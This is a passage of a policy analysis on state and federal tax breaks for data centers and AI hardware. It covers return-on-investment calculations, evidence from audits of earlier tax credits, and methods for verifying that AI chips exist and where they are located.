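Georgia's 2022 study took its 90 percent figure from JLARC because the state's program was too new to have its own record. For the 2025 study, Justice and Shepherd had information on 34 data centers that used the exemption or had applied for it, and a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states. They estimated that the exemption accounted for 30 percent of data center activity in Georgia.

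Justice and Shepherd used a fixed-effects regression, which compares each place with itself over time, so features that never change, such as climate or distance from the coast, drop out. If data center employment grows faster in a place after it adopts an exemption than it does elsewhere, this kind of model attributes the extra growth to the exemption. They also controlled for electricity prices for industrial and commercial customers, the availability of labor, and wages in data processing and web hosting, all of which change over time.

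This method is better than Virginia's because it starts from what data centers did, but it still has serious weaknesses, the most basic of which is its data. The researchers had no direct national count of data center jobs, so they estimated jobs from each building's floor area, using a ratio from Georgia's exemption applications. Their model therefore explains floor space more than employment. It also does not measure the value of equipment, which the exemption mainly covers, so an AI data center counts the same as an ordinary one of the same size, even if the AI racks cost several times as much.

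Legislatures also choose when to pass exemptions. North Carolina passed a tax break in 2009 while competing for an Apple data center, and Virginia wrote its 2008 exemption to attract one project. If the company already preferred the state, a regression will overstate the law's effect by including a project that was coming anyway. It can also understate the effect when a state passes an exemption because companies have started to avoid it.

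Justice and Shepherd do not publish the model's coefficients, the years it covers or a margin of error, and they do not explain how they converted its results into 30 percent. Without a margin of error, a reader cannot tell whether the data rule out a share of 10 or 40 percent. This matters because Virginia's figures imply a break-even share only eight points above 30 percent. Justice and Shepherd also describe 30 percent as the share since 2022, but apply it to every year from 2018 to 2030.

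The state's auditors then misreported the results. In a summary released on December 24, 2025, they credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 jobs in data center operations. In January they cut these figures to 8,505 and 1,641, and lowered their estimate of the value added to the state's economy from about $4.2 billion to less than $1.3 billion. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that the auditors did not explain the changes. Each new figure is 30 percent of the old one, which suggests that they had originally credited the exemption with every data center in the state.

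The corrected summary of Justice and Shepherd's work puts the cost at $42,646 per job. That average is low because construction accounts for 84 percent of the jobs, and work on a building usually ends within 18 months. Dividing the whole net cost by the operations jobs alone gives a cost to the state of about $264,000 per job in fiscal 2025.

### Do findings about other businesses apply?

In 2018 Bartik reviewed 34 estimates of how business incentives affect decisions to locate or expand. He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive it. JLARC used Bartik's scale to produce the 90 percent estimate for Virginia. The two results are compatible because the range describes incentives of typical size, and JLARC considered Virginia's unusually large.

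The share is likely to be higher for data centers. A data center can serve customers in other states over fiber, and it does not need suppliers and a large workforce nearby as a factory does. Sales tax also affects it more than most businesses because it spends so much on equipment, and it pays the tax again each time it replaces that equipment. JLARC notes that AI training in particular does not have to be near population centers, which gives developers more sites to choose from.

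Other evidence points to a lower share. According to Justice and Shepherd, companies usually consider tax breaks only in the last stage of choosing a site, after they have narrowed the list by disaster risk, infrastructure and the cost of power. In 2020, Virginia cut the requirements for its tax break in economically distressed areas to 10 jobs and $75 million of investment, but very few data centers have qualified under the lower requirements. JLARC found that many of these areas lack large, flat sites near high-voltage transmission lines.

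As a result, the but-for share probably varies widely by location. It should be close to zero where a site has no power, because companies won't build there even with a tax break, and low where a site is so good that they would build there even if they had to pay the tax. It should be highest where several states can offer nearly identical sites. A single figure for a whole state averages over these cases. For frontier AI, companies' greater freedom to choose a location raises the share, while the high cost of waiting for power lowers it. None of these studies estimates which effect is stronger.

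The Virginia and Georgia researchers also disagree about how competition between states affects exemptions. JLARC argued in 2019 that Virginia's exemption had become more influential because more states were competing for data centers. Justice and Shepherd argue that exemptions may become less effective as competition intensifies. Both can be right, because an exemption that most states offer gives none of them an advantage, but a state that repeals it alone is at a disadvantage. A state could therefore lose a large share of its data center investment by repealing its exemption, even if all the exemptions together cause little investment nationwide.

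### Virginia's return calculation

Virginia law requires the state to calculate the return on its data center exemption. The Virginia Department of Taxation reports the state economic development agency's estimates for investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The agency expects the data centers that use the exemption to generate $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, including property tax and the taxes that workers pay. The exemption saved the companies $3.23 billion.

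Let R be the $5.35 billion and C the $3.23 billion. With the exemption, the state and its localities collect R. Without it, a fraction f of the investment goes elsewhere, and the remaining companies pay their other taxes and the sales tax as well. Revenue would then be

(1 − f)(R + C).

The net gain from the exemption is the difference between the two:

R − (1 − f)(R + C) = f(R + C) − C.

This is positive only if f is greater than C / (R + C), which is 3.23 / 8.58, or about 38 percent.

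At a but-for share of 90 percent, the formula yields a gain of $4.49 billion, while the department's table reports $1.25 billion. The gap equals C because the department subtracts C from the revenue the state collects, as if Virginia had paid the companies $3.23 billion in cash. But an exemption involves no payment, and R never included that money. The state loses only the tax it would have collected from companies that would have come anyway, and the department's estimate of revenue without the exemption already includes that tax.

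The next table shows the results in billions of dollars. The state and local columns assume that the state bears 74 percent of the lost sales tax, as it did in fiscal 2023.

| But-for share | Net gain, state and local | State only | Local only | Department's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +4.49 | +1.31 | +3.18 | +1.25 |
| 30% | −0.66 | −1.15 | +0.49 | −3.89 |
| 12% | −2.20 | −1.89 | −0.32 | −5.44 |

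The row for 12 percent uses a value near the middle of Bartik's range. By the department's method, the exemption would need a share of 75 percent to break even, so the state has understated the case for the exemption. The department concedes this in its list of limitations, noting that the effective cost would exclude forgone tax on data centers that would not have come without the exemption.

The split between state and local governments may matter more than the total, because officials at each level could accept the same estimate and still disagree about the exemption. Virginia's state government gives up most of the sales tax, but localities collect about two-thirds of the new revenue, mainly through property tax. The state alone breaks even if the exemption caused 58 percent of the investment, while localities break even at 19 percent. At Georgia's estimate of 30 percent, Virginia's localities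 would gain about half a billion dollars and the state would lose more than twice that.

Georgia's table counts forgone tax the same way. For fiscal 2025, Justice and Shepherd subtract the full $474.2 million of forgone state tax from $41.5 million of new state revenue and report a loss of $432.6 million. But they also estimate that 30 percent of the data centers came because of the exemption, and the state would have collected no tax from those without it. Counting forgone tax only on the other 70 percent reduces the loss to about $290 million. For the state to break even, about 77 percent of the data centers would need to have come because of the exemption. That threshold is higher than Virginia's partly because the calculation excludes local property tax and compares each year's forgone tax with the same year's new revenue.

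JLARC's 2019 review has the same problem. It reported that the exemption brought in 72 cents of state revenue for each dollar spent, an average loss of $14.5 million a year. That calculation assumes that the exemption caused 90 percent of the activity, but it also counts the tax on all of the activity as lost. If 90 percent of the activity would not have come without the exemption, the state lost only about $5 million a year in tax and gained about $32 million a year overall. JLARC's more recent figure is 48 cents, which a column by the founding editor of Cardinal News describes as a 52-cent loss. The true result is better than that if the 48 cents come from investment that the exemption attracted, because the state could not have collected sales tax on that investment without the exemption.

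The formula for the cost of an additional dollar of investment, s/f, needs the same adjustment. It is correct for a cash grant, but for an exemption the lost revenue per additional dollar is (1 − f)s/f. A 6 percent exemption with a but-for share of 30 percent therefore costs 14 cents per additional dollar of investment, compared with 20 cents for a grant of the same size.

### What the return leaves out

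The break-even share depends on the estimate of R, which rests on some generous assumptions. Of the 9,395 jobs that companies reported for fiscal 2025, 7,785 already existed. Virginia's economic development agency counts these as saved, reasoning that a data center could become obsolete and close if its owner did not replace the equipment. The agency also includes taxes from about 22,000 jobs elsewhere in the economy, a number it estimates with a multiplier. Many of those workers would have had other jobs in Virginia and paid tax anyway. If R were a fifth lower, the break-even share would rise from 38 to 43 percent.

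Timing makes less difference. The state gives up the sales tax at once and collects the other taxes over five years. If those taxes arrived evenly and the state discounted them at 4 percent a year, the break-even share would be about 40 percent.

The five-year limit could bias the result in either direction. A building can generate property tax for decades, so the agency warns that five years may be too short. But the owner will also replace the servers after about five years, again free of sales tax, and most of the construction work will not recur. A calculation over a longer period would have to add later exemptions to C and later taxes to R.

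The calculation also omits local incentives, such as property tax abatements. Justice and Shepherd combined four large projects near Atlanta into a representative complex worth $2.28 billion, which would owe $33.6 million a year in local property tax. Local governments abated an average of 17 percent of the tax and collected $27.8 million. Abatements of that size would reduce R but not eliminate it. Some smaller taxes that Virginia's agency does not model, including one on electricity use, would raise R slightly.

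The return also leaves out the cost of public services. Local officials told JLARC that data centers impose few direct costs because they employ so few people. That is reasonable for the data centers themselves, but the return includes taxes paid by thousands of workers at other businesses, who use roads and send children to school. A full account would subtract the cost of serving any who moved to Virginia for the work.

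Higher electricity bills may be the largest cost outside the state budget. A study of Virginia's grid commissioned by JLARC found that data centers currently pay their full cost of service. Their growth is still likely to raise costs for everyone, because utilities will have to build power plants and transmission lines they would not otherwise need. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month after inflation. That is $168 million to $444 million a year for every million households.

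The exemption is responsible only for the share of these costs that comes from the investment it caused. Anyone who credits it with 90 percent of the tax revenue should also attribute to it about 90 percent of the increase in electricity bills. If the exemption caused little of the investment, bills would rise almost as much without it, and the policy's main cost would be lost tax revenue.

### What data centers do and what the tax break does

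Many of the figures in this debate describe the effects of all data centers, including any that would have been built without the tax breaks. JLARC's 2024 study estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. This estimate includes data centers that pay sales tax, and it would be the same if the exemption had influenced no company's decisions. About 59,000 of the jobs depend on construction and the initial purchase of equipment, so they last only as long as companies keep building.

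A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, summarized by Justice and Shepherd, estimated that data centers supported 95,200 jobs in Ohio in 2024 and that each dollar of forgone revenue produced $2.10 in taxes. That ratio measures the return on the tax break only if none of the data centers would have come without it. Watchdog groups often present a state's total forgone revenue as a loss, which assumes that all the data centers would have come anyway. Justice and Shepherd point this out about Good Jobs First.

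Georgia's claim of a high return on investment mixes gains to the economy with gains to the state budget. Justice and Shepherd calculate that the state's economy gains $2.86 for each dollar of forgone tax, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on services. They apply the 30 percent share. But the $2.86 is value added, mostly wages and business income, and only a small part of it reaches the state's budget. The comparison also favors the exemption because the exemption's figure includes activity that private companies pay for, while the alternative includes only public spending.

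The estimates of jobs and income come from input-output models, which use typical purchasing patterns to trace spending from one industry to the next. JLARC found that the standard model fits data centers badly. In the model, electricity accounts for less than 1 percent of the industry's output, while data center operators put it at about 40 percent of their operating costs. When JLARC corrected this, the estimated number of jobs that each operating job supports fell by about 20 percent.

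Researchers can check whether the predicted jobs and income appear by following counties over time. Bahar and Wright at the Brookings Institution, Hicks in his work on Texas, and a 2026 working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago all examine how data centers affect the counties that host them. Such research can improve the estimate of R, but it cannot be used to estimate f because it covers the effects of a data center after it arrives, not whether a tax break brought it there.

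The local tax benefit also varies too much between counties for a statewide average to describe it well. Loudoun County received 31 percent of its tax revenue from data centers in fiscal 2023, and neighboring Prince William County received 7 percent. JLARC calculated that a data center with $150 million of computer equipment would pay between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in property tax on that equipment over five years, depending on the Virginia county. A 6 percent sales tax exemption on the same equipment is worth $9 million. If these were the only two taxes, the exemption would break even if it caused 45 percent of the investment in the highest-tax county, or 96 percent in the lowest-tax one.

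### Data that would settle the question

Cardinal News argues that the only sure way to measure the exemption's effect is to end it and see whether data centers leave, but considers this too drastic. States have already made smaller changes that could serve as tests, such as the pauses in Arizona and Ohio. Researchers could compare new power requests and building permits there with those in similar states that kept their exemptions. They would have to account for companies that delay projects in the hope that the pause will end, since these delays would look like lost investment.

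Florida's recent law allows a cleaner comparison. Since August 2025, the state has limited its exemption to data centers with at least 100 megawatts of computing load. If the exemption affects investment, planned projects just below that size should become less common relative to larger ones in Florida, but not in neighboring states. Some companies will enlarge a 90-megawatt project to qualify, so researchers would need to check for an unusual number of projects just above the minimum. The test is relevant to AI because 100 megawatts is a plausible size for an AI data center.

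The minimum investment needed to qualify for Georgia's tax break depends on a county's population. Since 2022, a data center has needed $75 million of investment in a county of 49,000 people and $250 million in one of 51,000. Counties just above and below the population cutoff should otherwise be similar, so a difference in mid-sized projects between them would be evidence of the tax break's effect. The comparison would reveal little about frontier clusters, because they exceed every investment threshold in the law.

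Records of individual decisions would help even more. A state could require each applicant to disclose, in confidence, when it bought land, when it requested power and which other sites it had studied. Utilities could confirm many of the power requests, including those in other states. Researchers could then check whether the projects a state lost went to places with larger tax breaks or faster access to power.

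Any new estimate should use the value of equipment instead of estimated jobs, and should separate new buildings from replacement purchases. A company choosing among empty sites can respond to a tax difference fairly easily. Once it has a building and a power connection, it would have to abandon both to avoid tax on its next set of servers. Tax breaks therefore probably cause a much smaller share of replacement purchases than of initial ones, at least for the first few cycles. If so, a state could exempt only the first set of servers and still keep much of the investment. Companies already hold the purchase dates and serial numbers needed to test this.

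## Audits and studies of earlier business tax credits

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), raised its estimate of error and fraud in research tax relief from 3.6 percent of the money claimed to 16.7 percent after it first audited a random sample of claims. US states have little such evidence about data centers. Older credits for research, carbon storage and ordinary equipment offer the closest evidence on how often such claims are wrong and how tax breaks affect prices and investment.

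### Random audits of UK research claims

To qualify for the UK relief, a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily work out. Invoices can show what a company spent on a project, but not whether the project met this test. The company has to describe its work, and tax officials have to decide whether the description is accurate.

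HMRC (2023) fully audited a random sample of 500 claims that small and medium-sized companies made in 2020–21. About half contained some error. HMRC completely rejected a quarter of the claims because the company had done no qualifying research, although officers saw no specific sign of fraud in these claims. In another 19 percent, the company had done some research but claimed too much. Fewer than 10 percent of the claims, accounting for less than 5 percent of the money, showed signs of fraud.

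Most of the loss therefore came from mistakes, carelessness and generous descriptions of ordinary work. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives the invented example of a restaurant that claims for developing recipes on the advice of an agent, who keeps £1,600 of the £4,000 relief. A second random sample in the same report put the overall rate at 17.6 percent for 2021–22. Among small and medium-sized companies, the rate varied widely by type of claimant.

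| Group of claims, 2021–22 | Share of value that did not qualify |
|---|---|
| Hotels and catering | 91% |
| First-time claimants | 64% |
| Research spending of £10,000 to £20,000 | 50% |
| Information sector | 22% |
| Repeat claimants | 21% |
| Manufacturing | 15% |
| Research spending above £1 million | 12% |

Similar errors could occur under the US research credit, which can cover rented computing. A developer that counts routine work on a released model as research makes the same kind of error as the restaurant. But a frontier developer is more like the claimants at the bottom of the table than those at the top, and HMRC's estimate for the largest businesses is only 1.3 percent.

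That low figure is uncertain because HMRC based it on desk reviews of 106 claims, and a specialist reading a file may miss an error that a full audit would find. HMRC's previous method relied on assumptions and produced an even lower rate of 0.8 percent. Even a low error rate can involve large sums in frontier AI. If a developer claims the credit on $5 billion of rented computing and 1.3 percent of that does not qualify, the error covers $65 million of spending.

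Random sampling also works best with tens of thousands of claimants, as in the UK. Virginia's data center exemption had only 56 claimants in fiscal 2025. A sample of them might miss the one company whose error outweighed all the others, but the state could audit all 56.

### What the UK changed

HMRC increased its staff for checking research claims from about 100 people in 2020–21 to more than 500. In 2023–24 it checked 17 percent of claims, up from 10 percent a year earlier. Since August 2023, a company has had to file its claim online with a form that describes its projects and names the company officer responsible for the claim and any adviser who helped. Before then, about half of claimants had sent no supporting information.

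In more than 90 percent of claims with signs of fraud, the payment was to go to someone else's bank account, so HMRC now normally pays only the company making the claim. The government also capped cash payments to smaller companies at £20,000 plus three times the payroll taxes they owe, because offshore companies with hardly any UK staff had been routing work through the country to collect the relief.

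The estimated rate has since fallen by more than two-thirds, according to figures in HMRC's accounts for 2025–26.

| Year | Error and fraud, all claims | Amount | Smaller-company scheme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1,127 million | 24.4% | Random audits |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1,337 million | 25.8% | Random audits |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million | 14.7% | Random audits |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million | 11.1% | Random audits |
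| 2024–25 | 5.3% | £442 million | 11.0% | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | £475 million | 11.0% | Projection |

The improvement is probably real, because even the top of HMRC's range for 2023–24 (3.8 to 11.1 percent) is well below the 2021–22 estimate. The government cut the relief for smaller companies in April 2023, but this does not explain the fall, because the sampled claims covered accounting periods that ended in 2022–23, before the cut.

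It is harder to say which control had the most effect, but HMRC thinks the new form helped. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23, and their value fell furthest among small claims and in sectors such as hospitality and the arts. This suggests that having to describe their research deterred many companies with weak claims from filing, so part of the form's effect came before any audit.

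The checks burdened some honest companies. They took an average of 246 days in 2023–24, and almost a quarter led to no correction. HMRC upheld 207 complaints about its handling of research claims that year.

The problem is far from solved. The UK's public auditor has declined to give HMRC's spending accounts a clean opinion every year since 2019–20, most recently this July, partly because of these reliefs, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*. The newest measure is a free, voluntary service that advises smaller companies on the riskiest parts of a claim before they file it. It began as a 12-month pilot in May 2026, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*.

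Claimants of the US research credit could be required to state on a similar form how many GPU hours each project used and which cloud company supplied them. The cloud company could confirm the total, but only the developer would know how much of it was research. Audits would also have to be faster than the UK's to be useful for AI hardware. HMRC will probably not report a measured rate for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts. By then, an owner that replaces its racks every three years would already have claimed for the next set.

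### Chinese firms at the research threshold

China gives a lower tax rate to companies that report enough research spending, and some have reached the threshold by reporting ordinary costs as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms that the government certified as high-tech paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent. To qualify, a large firm had to spend at least 3 percent of its sales on research, a medium-sized firm 4 percent and a small one 6 percent.

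The lower tax rate applies to the firm's whole profit, so the last bit of research spending needed to qualify can save the firm much more in tax than the amount itself. Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 2.9 percent of sales. If it reports another 1 million yuan of research, bringing the total to 3 percent, it saves about 10 million in tax.

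As expected, firms in each size group clustered just above their own threshold and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned firms began to cluster at the 3 percent threshold only after a 2008 reform ended their low tax rates.

Chen and colleagues detected relabeling from changes in other costs. Chinese accounting rules grouped research with general administrative expenses, such as office salaries and business travel. At the threshold for large firms, these other expenses dropped by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research a firm needed to report. They fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 percent of the research reported by firms that responded to the program was relabeled spending. Some of the drop might reflect better bookkeeping or a real shift of money into research, but assuming that a quarter of it did barely changed the researchers' other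 estimates.

The firms relabeled costs in ways that no outsider could contradict, but they do not seem to have invented purchases. China's tax authority keeps the invoices that a firm exchanges with its suppliers and customers, so a fake purchase would have no matching sale.

The same distinction applies to AI hardware. A company would struggle to claim a tax break on accelerators it never bought, because there are few sellers and each chip has a serial number. It has much more freedom to decide how many engineer hours or cluster hours to call research. The study is therefore a closer guide to the research credit than to sales tax exemptions. Investment thresholds for data centers create a similar temptation only for projects near the threshold. The owner of a 95-megawatt data center in Florida might count some of its cooling as computing load to reach the state's 100-megawatt minimum, but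 the owner of a frontier cluster several times that size would have no need to.

The study also gives a reason to doubt the usual advice to avoid sharp thresholds. Chen and colleagues compared the Chinese program with a credit like the US one, which pays 20 percent of research spending above a base amount. The credit costs far less per dollar of additional research if no firms relabel, but the threshold costs less if firms relabel as much as they did in China.

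For example, suppose a company normally spends $100 million on research, which is also its base amount, and spends another $1.2 million because of the credit. After Chinese corporate tax, the credit is worth 15 cents per dollar above the base, so the government gives up $180,000 if the company reports honestly. If the company instead relabels other costs until 24 percent of what it reports is not research, it reports about $133 million and collects the credit on $33 million. The government then gives up about $5 million for the same $1.2 million of additional research, or more than $4 per additional dollar of research.

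A threshold reduces this problem because only firms that apply for certification can benefit, so officials can concentrate their audits on them. In the researchers' simulations, the two designs cost the same when relabeling under the credit falls to about 14 percent of reported research. Frontier AI hardware has so few buyers that a tax authority might be able to audit every claim for a credit and keep relabeling below that level without a threshold.

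### Carbon-storage credits without a monitoring plan

A credit that pays for a measured quantity can fail even when the law requires the measurement. Section 45Q of the US tax code gives companies a credit for each metric ton of carbon dioxide they capture and store underground. The IRS grants the credit, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves a monitoring plan for each storage site and collects annual reports of how much carbon the site holds. Since 2009, IRS guidance has required claimants to have an approved plan, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Do it right* (2020).

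In November 2019, Senator Robert Menendez asked J. Russell George, the Treasury inspector general for tax administration, why the carbon oxide credits companies had claimed did not match the storage they had reported to the EPA. George replied the following April in a letter that Tax Notes published as *TIGTA Says Numerous Improper Carbon Oxide Credits Claimed* (2020). He reported that 672 taxpayers had claimed just over $1 billion from 2010 to 2019. Ten of them claimed 99.9 percent of that amount, including $894 million, or 87 percent of the total, without an approved plan.

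The letter shows that the government had no approved way to check the claims, but not that the carbon escaped or was never injected. The IRS had examined 17 of the 25 tax returns in question and rejected the whole credit in 14 cases, worth about $531 million. It had not disallowed the remaining $363 million or so, though some audits were still open. Three members of Congress, Warren, King and Khanna, later wrote that taxpayers who broke the monitoring rules had been awarded close to $900 million, but that figure includes the credits that the IRS rejected.

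The IRS had no agreement with the EPA to tell it about claims, and neither the IRS manual nor the instructions for the tax form directed examiners to contact the EPA. But the EPA posted every approved plan on its website, so an examiner could have quickly checked the ten largest claimants against those plans.

The Carbon Capture Coalition, which represents companies and groups that support the technology, responded that "there is no problem with the credit" and blamed a few irresponsible claimants. The coalition was right that the rule was clear, but a company could claim the credit without first proving that it had a plan, and would lose the money only if an examiner chose to audit its return.

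George wrote that the IRS would need a special campaign to examine every claimant. In February 2024, after Congress had made the credit more generous, the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2024) was still asking whether the IRS had ever started one.

None of the main US tax benefits for computing pays by the unit of computing work. One that did, such as a credit for each GPU hour of public research, would be open to the same failure, because the IRS would grant the credit but an agency with technical staff would have to measure the hours. State exemptions already divide the work in a similar way, since an economic development agency often approves a project while the tax department gives up the revenue. Virginia's tax department at least sees the reports operators send to the development agency, so it can spot claims that don't match.

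Computing hardware is easier to check than carbon dioxide a mile underground, because an inspector can count racks and a chip seller can confirm the serial numbers. The work those racks did last year is harder to check because, like the carbon, it can't be observed directly now. For both computing work and stored carbon, the tax agency could reject any claim without an approval number from the agency that does the measuring. The carbon credit had only ten large claimants, so that check would have stopped most of the improper claims before they reached an examiner.

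### Equipment credits and equipment prices

An honest claim can still waste public money if the seller raises its price. Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, used equipment price data to measure how much of an investment tax credit reaches suppliers. He found that a 10 percent credit raised prices by 3.5 to 7 percent for several years. Workers who made the equipment also earned more. He estimated a short-run supply elasticity of about 1, the same as in the intermediate case for chips described earlier, in which sellers keep half of a subsidy.

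If a 35 percent credit for AI chips had a proportional effect, prices would rise by about 12 to 25 percent. On a $10 billion purchase, sellers would take between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion of the $3.5 billion credit.

Other economists soon disputed the result. Whelan (1999), at the Federal Reserve, argued that changes in tax incentives had happened to coincide with changes in equipment makers' costs. For example, if Congress raises a credit in a year when steel becomes more expensive, machine prices will rise for a reason unrelated to the credit. Once he accounted for these costs, he found no link between tax incentives and equipment prices. In *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, Hassett and Hubbard (1999) looked at the world market and concluded that most countries, probably including the United States, can buy more equipment without raising its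 price much.

Economists can reproduce Goolsbee's finding with his original figures and years, but revised price data and additional years both shrink the effect. The remaining effect depends heavily on the statistical method. For equipment in general, a large and lasting price increase now looks unlikely.

AI chips differ from equipment in general, though. Goolsbee found the largest price increases where manufacturers had long order backlogs and faced little competition from imports. For most of 2026, buyers of AI chips faced a backlog and had few alternatives, since TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, could not meet demand. Hassett and Hubbard's argument is also weaker for AI chips, because a handful of American companies buy so much of the world's supply that a US credit would affect the world price. The older studies therefore raise more concern about a federal credit for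 chips than about a state exemption, especially if the shortage returns. These studies are a better guide to the effects of subsidizing transformers and cooling equipment, which have more suppliers.

The working paper version, Goolsbee (1997), reports that prices rose more for equipment when most of its buyers could use the subsidy. A refundable credit might therefore raise chip prices more than an ordinary one, because more buyers could use it.

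### Which companies respond to faster depreciation

Expensing is the main federal tax benefit for AI hardware, and the best-known evidence on its effects comes from temporary versions that Congress introduced in two recessions. In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, Zwick and Mahon (2017) analyzed tax data for more than 120,000 US firms. Faster deductions are worth more for equipment that firms would otherwise write off slowly, so they compared industries that buy long-lived equipment with those that buy short-lived equipment. They estimated that the policy raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent from 2001 to 2004 and by 16.9 percent from 2008 to 2010, relative to investment that did not qualify.

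If all of that was new investment, the but-for share was about 9 percent in the first period and 14 percent in the second. If expensing is worth 2.6 cents per dollar of AI chips, as estimated earlier, an additional dollar of investment would cost the government about 18 to 28 cents, compared with 9 cents at a but-for share of 30 percent. The true cost could be higher, because a temporary tax break encourages companies to buy early what they would have bought later anyway. Today's rule is permanent, so companies have no such reason to buy early, and its effect could also be smaller.

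Small firms responded 95 percent more strongly than large ones. Firms responded when the deduction reduced their next tax payment, but hardly at all when they had no taxable profit and would have to wait for the saving. Both findings suggest that expensing has a weak effect on frontier AI compute. The largest cloud companies can use the deduction immediately, but large firms responded least. A fast-growing company that borrows to buy GPUs and makes a loss may need the money more, but it gets nothing from the deduction until it owes tax.

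The comparison is loose for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on hardware, since few of the large firms in the study can have resembled them. AI racks also have a short tax life of five years, so they gain less from expensing than the long-lived equipment that benefited most in the study. If the policy does shift investment in AI data centers, the effect is probably larger for on-site power equipment depreciated over 15 or 20 years than for the chips.

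## Technical ways to check that computing hardware exists and how it is used

A tax authority could use existing methods to check that AI chips exist, roughly where they are and how much electricity they use, but it has no cheap way to check what the computing was for. A claim for frontier AI compute can depend on five facts: that the chips exist, that they are where the claimant says, who uses them, how much computing they did, and whether the law supports that kind of computing.

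Researchers designed most of the methods below to enforce export controls or international agreements on AI. Nobody has published a test of them on tax claims, so their use for tax is an inference. A company that wants money has a reason to cooperate, which makes a tax authority's job easier in one respect. But a dishonest taxpayer invents or exaggerates chips and training runs, rather than hiding them as a smuggler or treaty violator would.

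### Inventories and site visits

The most basic check uses serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection in which the owner first sends an inventory, a map of the racks and delivery records. Inspectors then find a random sample of the chips, compare their serial numbers with the inventory, take photographs and report any discrepancies.

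A tax authority could also ask the chip seller for its own list of serial numbers. This is third-party reporting, or information from someone other than the claimant. The authority could use the list to catch claims for invented chips and find any chip claimed by two companies.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5 percent of 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1 percent are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance.

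Serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

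Site visits take a lot of labor, and the two researchers would reserve them for risky cases. A live video tour costs less. The auditor directs an employee through the building and makes unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, to guard against recorded or AI-generated video. The auditor could also require the owner to ship a few randomly chosen chips to an inspector within 24 to 48 hours. That would help show that chips had stayed in a particular country, but it would work less well for a state tax exemption, because a truck can cross several US states in two days.

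The cost of on-site inspections is a smaller obstacle for data center tax breaks than for exports because there are few claimants. Virginia has 56 and could visit them all. Inspectors would learn how many chips each company had and how it arranged them, which is information that competitors would want, but they would not see the company's models or data. A visit shows only what was there that day.

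### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can help prove its location between visits by answering messages over the internet. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers from the server for each millisecond of the round trip, as *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) explains.

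If a server in Ashburn, Virginia, gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers. A reply from Columbus, Ohio, almost 500 kilometers away, would take at least 4.8 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. Each server's reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented cloud GPUs and rejects any claimed location outside the overlap.

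The method is fairly coarse for state taxes. A circle of 200 kilometers around Ashburn, Virginia, includes parts of Maryland, West Virginia and Pennsylvania, so a quick reply would show that a chip had not gone to Texas, but not that it was still in Virginia.

A slow reply proves little, because it can have innocent causes. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, points out that the computer's operating system, its network card and the internet all add unpredictable delays. An owner can slow a reply on purpose but has limited room to speed it up. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fiber, so with a special radio link the chip could be up to 150 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Theft of the secret key is a greater danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,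 consider it the main security problem, because whoever has the key can fake the chip's location.

Avellar and Grunewald, citing a study by Brass and Aarne, put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says Brass and Aarne estimated a much lower total, less than $1 million over several years. Even $12.5 million a year is small next to the $600 million that a 6 percent sales tax exemption saves on $10 billion of chips.

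Engineers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Nvidia's current monitoring service is optional, and *5G CATS* notes that the data center operator can switch it off. This is a serious flaw for catching smugglers, but it matters less for a tax break, because the government could give the benefit only to companies that keep the service on.

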